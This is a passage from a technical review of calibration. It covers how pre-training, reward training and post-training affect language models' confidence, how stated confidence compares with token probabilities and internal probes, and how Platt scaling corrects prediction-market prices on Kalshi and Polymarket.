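The last step is about which improvements are easy. A model generates one token at a time, so it has to adjust its first token before it has produced an answer. To do this, it must be able to compute from the question alone how its answers will divide among the possible meanings, but it doesn't need to know which meaning is right. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only weaker versions of this step and of the assumption about pre-training, so the evidence for the full explanation is mostly experimental.

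The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia or factual questions and two sets of maths problems. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. With 50 samples, a true share of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the confidence measured for any single question is rough. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

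Base models were often miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step about maths. The theory predicts this, because a model can't compute its final answer in advance. Unexpectedly, the models were underconfident on grade-school problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, what share of a model's answers would have each meaning. Models for which it predicted these shares well tended to be better calibrated. This result supports the explanation more directly than the failures on maths, which could have other causes.

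The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. None of their four datasets contains questions about future events, so the good results for base models may not hold for forecasts.

### Reward training and the KL penalty

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a rater or program gives each a reward r, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the text doesn't degenerate. Training then tries to maximize

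average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π_base is the starting model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. (In practice the starting model has often already been through imitation training.) The distribution that maximizes this is

π(answer) ∝ π_base(answer) × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers A and B, the total cancels:

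π(A) / π(B) = exp((r_A − r_B) / β) × π_base(A) / π_base(B)

Reward training changes the odds in the same way that a pricing kernel does for a binary contract. The kernel multiplies the odds by the relative value of a dollar in the two outcomes, and reward training multiplies them by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. In a 2022 paper, Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpreted the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. But a reward reflects what raters liked or what a program accepted, so it is evidence about truth only to the extent that the outputs they liked or accepted are true.

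Overconfidence can arise even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Take a large group of questions that the model can't tell apart, with two possible answers, where A is right 70% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. If the base model is calibrated and gives A 70%, the formula produces these results:

| β | Trained model's probability of A | How often A is right |
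|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 70% |

A student who gets a point for each correct answer, and thinks A has a 70% chance of being right, should choose A every time, not 70% of the time. Training a language model with the same scoring likewise pushes it to choose A almost every time. If the model then gives A a probability of 99%, that number describes how often it will answer A and is a poor estimate of the chance that A is right.

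Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning pushes answers with even a slight advantage towards certainty. According to the formula, this happens only if β is small compared with the difference in reward, or there is no penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training under the penalty as redistributing probability within the base model's distribution. This fits the formula, under which an answer that starts with zero probability can't gain any.

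The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training only approximates, so dividing by exp(r/β) is not enough to recover the base model's probabilities. Its main qualitative prediction does appear in experiments. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of a 2.8-billion-parameter model's first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

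### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement is from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compared the probabilities the model gave to answer letters on part of MMLU, the 57-subject test, with how often those answers were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints the report's two calibration diagrams.

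In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer models. They tested each post-trained model with and without its chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

| Model (billions of parameters) | ECE of base model | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
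| Llama 3.1 (70) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy by 9 percentage points, to 58%, but worsened its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.42. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. A model with 58% accuracy would score about 0.42 if it were always 100% confident in its chosen answer. Most of the worsening occurred even without the chat template, so it comes mainly from the training rather than the chat format.

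Post-training made some models' calibration worse while hardly changing their accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B answered about 72% of MMLU questions correctly both before and after post-training, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.044 to 0.213. If all of that error is overconfidence, the post-trained model gave its chosen answers an average probability of about 93%. Mistral-7B's ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.223, and its accuracy also stayed the same. On easier questions about grade-school science, the ECE of the three models tested rose by only 0.005 to 0.044.

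Some post-trained models have done much better. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on US medical licensing questions, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers that GPT-3.5 gave the same average probability were right 55% of the time. The same probability can therefore correspond to very different accuracy in different models, even on the same test.

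A model's confidence also carries less information when many questions receive the same extreme value. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Any correction curve has to give all of a model's questions at 1.0 the same corrected value.

It is less clear which stage of post-training worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was severely miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes miscalibration to preference training, which can shift probability from the alternatives to the preferred answer.

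However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that found instruction tuning and synthetic data to be the main causes of miscalibration. Imitation training uses cross-entropy, but this calibrates the model to its new examples. If those examples are all confident and correct, their frequencies may not match how often the model will be right on other questions.

Xie and colleagues used several methods to further train a Qwen3 model that had already been post-trained. Training it to imitate correct answers reduced its average expected calibration error (ECE) across seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. They report that more reinforcement learning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers both made its confidence less reliable. Because the model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment is stronger evidence that imitation training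 can repair calibration than it is of what damaged it.

Post-training may also make the probabilities more sensitive to how a question is phrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2, an older model, on rephrased questions. The base version was well calibrated on individual phrasings, while the chat version's answers varied more between phrasings.

### The answer after a chain of reasoning

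Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The probability of the final answer token is then P(answer | question, reasoning). By this point the reasoning usually contains the conclusion, so the model only has to repeat it. Suppose 70% of a model's chains conclude A and 30% conclude B, and it repeats the conclusion with a probability of 0.99. Every single run will show an answer probability of 0.99. The probability of A given only the question is

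0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.696

and the only practical way to estimate it is to sample many chains and count the answers.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning raised the probability of the final answer whether or not it was right. To find out why, the researchers took 3,900 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

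| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.498 |
| Question and reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with the same number of random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Copying the conclusion is a convincing explanation for the lost quality, because masking the answer restored almost all of it. Reasoning length doesn't explain the loss convincingly, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

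On a set of visual maths problems, reasoning lowered the ranking score of the answer's probability from 0.43 to 0.22 but raised that of agreement among ten samples from 0.35 to 0.68. Ranking answers well doesn't make the share of agreeing samples a probability. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school maths and overconfident on competition problems, so 70% agreement could mean more than a 70% chance of being correct on the first set and less on the second.

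The probabilities within the chain of reasoning may be more informative than the final one. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages a measure of confidence over all the tokens in the chain and finds that this average separates right chains from wrong ones. Length may explain part of this result. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that the way the method scores chains of different lengths can be mistaken for a signal about correctness. Before using such an average, one should check that it still separates right from wrong among chains of similar length.

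## What a model's stated confidence measures

Anyone can ask a language model how sure it is, even if its developer doesn't offer access to token probabilities. The stated number is generated text like the rest of the reply, so the model also assigns a probability to generating that number.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, express this as a formula. If a model writes some reasoning, an answer and then a number c, the chance that it writes a particular number is

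P(c | question, reasoning, answer)

A language model's output distribution gives the probability that it will write "90%", which is different from a 90% probability that its answer is right. A model could write "90%" after every answer, right or wrong. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they express it. That fairly describes pre-training, but the numbers many models state contain some information about their accuracy.

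Training can make almost any word stand for a level of confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained a model to label its answers with one of five levels of confidence. Random first names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as labels than ordered words from "lowest" to "highest".

### Ways of asking

| Method | What the model receives | What counts as its confidence |
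|---|---|---|
| Before an attempt | The question, with a request not to answer yet | The number it writes |
| With the answer | The question | A number in the same reply |
| After the answer | The question and its own answer | A number in a second reply |
| Rating a proposed answer | The question and an answer from any source | A number, or the token probability of "True" |
| Average over number tokens | Any of the prompts that ask for a number | The average of all the numbers it could write, weighted by their probabilities |
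| Sample agreement | The question, many times | The share of replies that give the same answer |

A single stated confidence does not show which other numbers the model might have given. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 0.6, "90" a probability of 0.3 and "50" a probability of 0.1. It will usually write 95, but the average is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 89. Someone without access to token probabilities can estimate this average by asking the model several times. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on computer tasks, averages five numbers that the model states before attempting each task.

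Sample agreement doesn't require the model to state a number, but Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) also combine it with stated confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital three times. It answers "Canberra" twice, with stated confidence of 90% and 80%, and "Sydney" once, with 70%. Two of the three answers are Canberra, so agreement is 67%. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence gives (90 + 80) / (90 + 80 + 70), or 71%. Both measures describe how consistently the model answers, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100% on both.

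### Early results that seemed to disagree

The first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. When models answered open questions and then judged whether their own answers were true, the probability they gave to "True" was also fairly well calibrated. These results concern token probabilities, mostly from models without preference training.

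Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Just Ask for Calibration* that post-trained models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities with which the models gave their answers. The table shows the calibration errors they reported for GPT-4. For the last column, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess it rated most likely.

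| Questions | Probability of the answer | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as using squared errors, so these values are best compared only with one another. Asking for alternatives helped most on the harder questions. Stated confidence wasn't always better than answer probabilities, however. On the science questions, it had a larger error for Claude 1.

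Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, and found them badly overconfident. Most of the confidence levels the models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, but their accuracy was much lower. Agreement among a model's sampled answers to the same question was better than its stated confidence at identifying wrong answers.

The two papers are compatible. Tian and colleagues made a relative claim, and a calibration error of 0.201 can be better than 0.219 and still be large. Many developers didn't offer token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They therefore found that stated confidence beat sample agreement, not token probabilities read directly.

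Xiong and colleagues preferred agreement because it ranked answers better. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random numbers and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always states 80%. Its stated confidence has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. If its samples agree 100% of the time on questions it gets right and 90% of the time on those it gets wrong, agreement has an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.18. Agreement is therefore better for finding mistakes in this example, even though it is less well calibrated than stated confidence.

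### The same answers with a different winner

Whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated can depend on the prompt used to measure token probability, even when the answers, the stated numbers and the measure of calibration stay the same. When Kim and Kang measured token probability after the bare question, its expected calibration error differed from that of stated confidence by 0.304 on average. Measuring it after the prompt that had produced the answers changed this difference by 0.287. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, switching prompts clearly changed which of the two was better calibrated.

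The bare question makes token probabilities look well calibrated on hard questions and poorly calibrated on easy ones, mostly because expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. If a model is right 60% of the time, its ECE is therefore at least 0.45 with the bare question and 0.13 with the full prompt. If it is right 30% of the time, the minimums are 0.15 and 0.43.

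The ranking of answers changed too. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, overtaking the 0.702 for stated confidence. Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Kim and Kang found similar shifts in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the shift was small for four of the five main models, probably because both prompts asked for a single letter.

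Kim and Kang also supplied answers and asked the models only for a probability. The models gave correct answers probabilities only 5.6 percentage points higher than plausible wrong ones. They gave both answers the same probability in 46% of pairs, and gave the correct answer a lower one in 22%. On trivia questions, changing a correct answer from one accepted form to the benchmark's preferred form raised its probability by 11.4 points, so the wording of an answer could affect the stated probability more than its correctness did.

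### Accuracy signals inside the model

A model's internal state contains more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. This state is a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations that predicts some quantity. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters attempt every question 50 times. For each model, they fitted a probe to predict the share of correct attempts from the model's activations before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. They fitted another probe to predict the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine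 below 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

Random directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular, so the result means that the two directions were about as unrelated as random ones. Their predictions could still be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated even though a graph puts them on perpendicular axes.

The relation also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar measured how activations differed between high and low stated confidence, and between high and low accuracy. When they asked only for a confidence rating, the two differences pointed in somewhat similar directions, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model hadn't yet written any reasoning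 that could contaminate the rating.

They then used the accuracy probe's estimate of the chance that each answer was correct to adjust the stated numbers. While the model generated its rating, they added a multiple of the "confidence" direction to the activations, choosing the multiple that should make the rating match the probe's estimate. On competition maths, this steering reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

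These errors are not directly comparable with those in other studies, because Miao and Ungar averaged 50 stated numbers per question and compared that average with the share of 50 attempts that were correct. The steering also adds no knowledge, so someone who has the probe could report its estimate instead. But the experiment shows that a model's stated number can be poor even when its activations contain the information for a much better one.

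Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but got only 57.2% of trivia questions right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while a probe of its activations reached 0.805. In an earlier study by Cacioli, other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

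### Fine-tuning on confidence data

Training might teach a model to state its confidence accurately if it already has the information to do so. Cacioli had Gemma answer 2,000 questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The original preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model had no examples of low confidence to learn from. After training, its AUROC fell to 0.509, where 0.5 is chance.

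In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

Cacioli describes the targets as self-consistency, but they count correct answers rather than matching ones. Ten identical wrong answers would agree perfectly but get a target of 5%. The targets' reported AUROC of 0.999 therefore depends on an answer key, which a user asking a new question doesn't have.

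Wang and colleagues used finer targets. They started from reasoning models that stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. For each maths question, they sampled 50 responses and gave each one the target

target = 0.5 × (share of responses that were right) + 0.5 × (1 if this response was right, 0 if not)

If 60% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a confidence target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30. The average target is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as the success rate. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers selected equal numbers of responses for each target value. They trained the model on the confidence in every response but on the reasoning in only the correct ones, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate mistakes.

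| Qwen3-8B | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.344 | 0.142 | 0.719 | 0.799 |
| General questions, not used in training | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.657 | 0.612 |

On general questions, the model was less overconfident after training, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. It had apparently learned to state lower numbers more often without learning when to do so on unfamiliar subjects. Wang and colleagues designed this training mainly to prepare models for reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated statements.

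### Difficulty and reasoning

Overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

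One test compared models' stated confidence with known probabilities from US life tables. The models guessed how long a person of a given sex and minimum age would live, and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, they stated 34.2% on average when the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Their stated confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the real chance did.

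Models sold as reasoning models did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the correct chance, compared with 0.48 for the others. Writing out reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because the researchers asked all the models to think step by step. The reasoning models were also generally larger or newer and had different training.

### Frontier models in 2026

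Some large models now state quite informative confidence levels. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some almost impossible to answer, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, its score would have been 0.143, so its stated confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question.

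Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25%. This doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%, whatever its accuracy.

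*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematical proofs. For almost all the models tested, the errors were largest when stated confidence was high.

Two leading models differed greatly on the same task in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). The models searched synthetic financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. In one condition they had only the relevant files, and in the other the full folder. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

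| Model and files | Number of answers | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant files | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, relevant files | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, full folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Fable 5 looks well calibrated here, but when it had the relevant files, only 13 of the 20 answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers, for example because a date was in a different format. A more lenient grader accepted 46 more answers across all six models. If these were spread evenly, each model's accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points, which is too little to close GPT-5.6-sol's 16-point gap.

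The gap between stated confidence and actual success was far larger on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After excluding problems that were already solved or badly stated, they had 87 left. The model's stated chance of settling each one averaged 61.7%. In about three weeks it settled nine, or 10.3%.

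The selection of problems explains part of this gap. If a model's estimates contain random errors, keeping only those above 50% favours problems whose chances it has overestimated. Its estimates might be less inflated for problems somebody else chose. But selection alone probably doesn't explain a sixfold error, and the model had the information that it was choosing problems it could probably solve.

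Results from small models therefore apply only partly to larger ones. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was also near the maximum, at least 90% for every answer, when it had only the relevant files, but Claude Opus 4.6's covered the full range. The experiments on activations used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether accuracy and stated confidence are as separate in frontier models. Sensitivity to the prompt probably persists in larger models, given Kim and Kang's results, but they didn't test models that reason before answering.

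### Reading a stated percentage

A stated percentage is most useful for comparing one model's answers across similar questions asked in the same way. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done better to start with those 17. The AUROC was 0.714, with a standard error of about 0.1 because there were only nine successes.

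Small differences between stated numbers mean little. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5. A model that writes 95% for one answer and 90% for another may have just rounded differently.

A user can't infer how often a model is wrong from its stated confidence alone. Answers that GPT-5.6-sol gave with 98% confidence were wrong about one time in six on Sánchez's questions, and the error rate could be quite different on other tasks. To estimate it, a user needs a record of the same model's answers to similar questions, with the same prompt. For future events, that record has to come from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known.

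Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single confidence figure doesn't show, but it can't rule out a consistent mistake. Gemma 3 4B got 36.5% of Cacioli's training questions wrong in all ten attempts.

Users should also check which event the percentage refers to. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra correctly answered two further conjectures only because the written versions left out necessary conditions. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both because the answers didn't settle the problems mathematicians had meant to pose.

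## Correcting numbers with past outcomes

Anyone who has a record of past numbers and their outcomes can use it to correct new numbers, without knowing why the old ones were wrong. Researchers use the same formula for market prices and for model outputs:

logit(corrected) = a + b · logit(raw)

The method is called Platt scaling, after John Platt, who published it in 1999 for an older kind of machine-learning classifier. The shift a moves every logit up or down by the same amount. A slope b above 1 stretches logits away from zero, which corrects underconfidence, and a slope below 1 shrinks them toward zero, which corrects overconfidence. Fitting a and b means finding the values that would have given the highest probability to the outcomes that occurred.

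Several other methods are special cases of the formula:

| Method | Shift a | Slope b | Example | What 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | fitted | fitted | a = −0.2, b = 1.5 | 74% |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | fitted, with b = 1/T | T = 2, so b = 0.5 | 60% |
| Extremizing | usually 0 | above 1 | b = √3 | 81% |

Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected number never falls when the raw number rises, without assuming a formula for the curve. Suppose equal numbers of contracts at 60, 65 and 70 cents win 58%, 67% and 63% of the time. The last two win rates are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them and corrects both 65 and 70 cents to 65%. It can fit a curve of any rising shape, but it easily fits bends that are only chance variation.

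### Distortions that shift and distortions that stretch

A pricing kernel shifts the logit by the same amount at every probability. For the earlier ratio of 1.5, that shift is 0.41. A wrong temperature changes only the slope, and the favorite–longshot bias mostly changes the slope because it pulls prices towards 50 cents from both sides.

| Distortion | Raw number for a 20% event | 50% event | 80% event | Correction |
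|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ratio of 1.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% | a = −0.41, b = 1 |
| Logits shrunk by a third | 28% | 50% | 72% | a = 0, b = 1.5 |
| Temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 | 6% | 50% | 94% | a = 0, b = 0.5 |

A record of longshots alone can't distinguish a risk premium from the favorite–longshot bias, since a 20% event costs 27 or 28 cents in both cases. It takes favourites as well to see whether the error changes direction. (The bias is also only roughly a constant slope. The straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi prices corresponds to a slope of about 1.13 at 5 and 95 cents, but 1.04 at 70 cents.)

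When a fit pools many contracts, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and go undetected. Suppose half the contracts trading at 60 cents pay out in bad times, with a kernel ratio of 1.5, and half pay out in good times, with a ratio of 1/1.5. The real chance of a payout is 50% for the first half and 69% for the second. Together they pay out 59.6% of the time, so 60 cents looks like an almost perfect estimate in the pooled record, although every price is off by 9 or 10 percentage points.

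If a dataset includes both the Yes and the No side of each contract with equal weight, the fitted shift is always zero, because an error that makes Yes too expensive makes No too cheap by the same amount. Such a dataset would hide the overpricing of Yes that Bartlett and O'Hara found in Kalshi's contracts on people and companies.

Reward training also shifts the logit, but across questions the shifts can look like a slope. If raters simply preferred answers that begin with "Yes", the logit of Yes would rise by the same amount on every question. A reward for correct answers instead raises the logit of whichever answer is right more often. In the earlier example with β = 1, this turns 70% into 78% and, by symmetry, 30% into 22%. These shifts have opposite signs, but both move the number further from 50%, so a pooled fit can correct most of the effect with a slope of about 0.7.

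### Political and weather prices

The largest set of fitted slopes for prediction markets is in Le (2026), *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le used prices between 5 and 95 cents and fitted the formula separately by subject and by time until trading closed. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Last hour | 3–6 hours | 1–2 days | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
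|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50%. With a slope of 1.83 and no shift, a price of 70 cents a few days before the close has a corrected logit of 1.83 × 0.847 = 1.55, or about 83%. Weather prices in the last hours were too extreme, and a slope of 0.69 corrects 70 cents to 64%. Similarly, Qiu and Qiu found that Polymarket's temperature favourites were too expensive six hours before the peak.

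The pattern doesn't depend on the formula. Isotonic regression converted a price of 75 cents to 89% for politics, 69% for weather, and between 74% and 78% for the other four subjects. The expected calibration error was 0.117 for politics and at most 0.022 for the others. A study of about one million questions on four forecasting platforms also found good calibration overall but bias in some important subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026).

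The 83% figure is much less certain than you would expect from the number of trades, partly because it leaves out the shift. Le split each subject into 36 groups by time to close and size of trade. The average shift across the political groups is almost exactly zero, but the shifts of individual groups are typically about 0.2 in either direction. A shift of that size would move the 83% to anywhere from 79% to 85%.

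The weighting of trades makes a bigger difference. In the table's slopes, a trade of 10,000 contracts counts as much as 10,000 trades of one contract. If every trade counts equally, the political slope for two days to a week falls by 0.54, to about 1.29, and a price of 70 cents is corrected to 75% instead of 83%. Large political trades on Kalshi took place at prices especially close to 50%, but Le could not establish the same pattern on Polymarket. Someone who sees a price of 70 cents in the news usually doesn't know how large the trades behind it were, so they have no good reason to choose 83% over 75%.

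Trades on the same event also share an outcome. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as for independent trades. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the 58.7 million Kalshi trades in the fits carry about as much information as 23,000 independent ones. The political trades concern only 850 events, and the data include only one US presidential election. Le also estimated slopes for groups of trades divided by subject, time and trade size, and about half of the variation among these slopes is estimation noise.

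Even so, political markets are probably underconfident. Their slopes averaged 1.45 on Polymarket and 1.61 on Kalshi over the same horizons. The similarity is weaker confirmation than it looks, because traders on the two exchanges were often betting on the same elections.

The "politics" category also combines contracts that need different corrections. Slopes for contracts on state governors ranged from 1.19 to 4.02 depending on the time to close, while those for contracts on the Trump administration ranged from 0.54 to 1.64. A single correction for all political contracts could therefore move the price of a contract on a presidential appointment in the wrong direction.

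### Sports prices in the last ten minutes

Prices for ice hockey games between 30 minutes and four hours before the close need no correction, as Moshrefi found, and the same is true of basketball and baseball. In the last ten minutes, the fitted slopes were far above 1, which means that prices were too close to 50%:

| League | Weeks of data in 2026 | Trades, all times | Slope in the last ten minutes |
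|---|---|---|---|
| NBA (basketball) | 11 | 13.0 million | 1.62 |
| MLB (baseball) | 7 | 7.1 million | 2.05 |
| NHL (ice hockey) | 10 | 2.8 million | 4.56 |

Judging by the leagues' usual schedules for those weeks, the 23 million trades cover fewer than 2,000 games. That is more than 10,000 trades per game, and all the trades on one game depend on the same result. Only games that were still close near the end had late prices between 10 and 40 cents, which for hockey probably leaves a few hundred games at most. This is enough to show that teams at those prices won far too rarely, but not to measure the slope precisely.

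The formula also fits these prices badly. The second curve Moshrefi fitted, p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ), is Platt scaling with a shift of zero, so its agreement with Platt scaling is less reassuring than Moshrefi suggests. Its slope γ was only 1.27 to 1.31 in all three leagues. A 40-cent contract should win 37% of the time with a slope of 1.3, or 14% of the time with a slope of 4.56 and no shift, but in the hockey data it almost never won. The real curve resembles a step, which neither version can reproduce.

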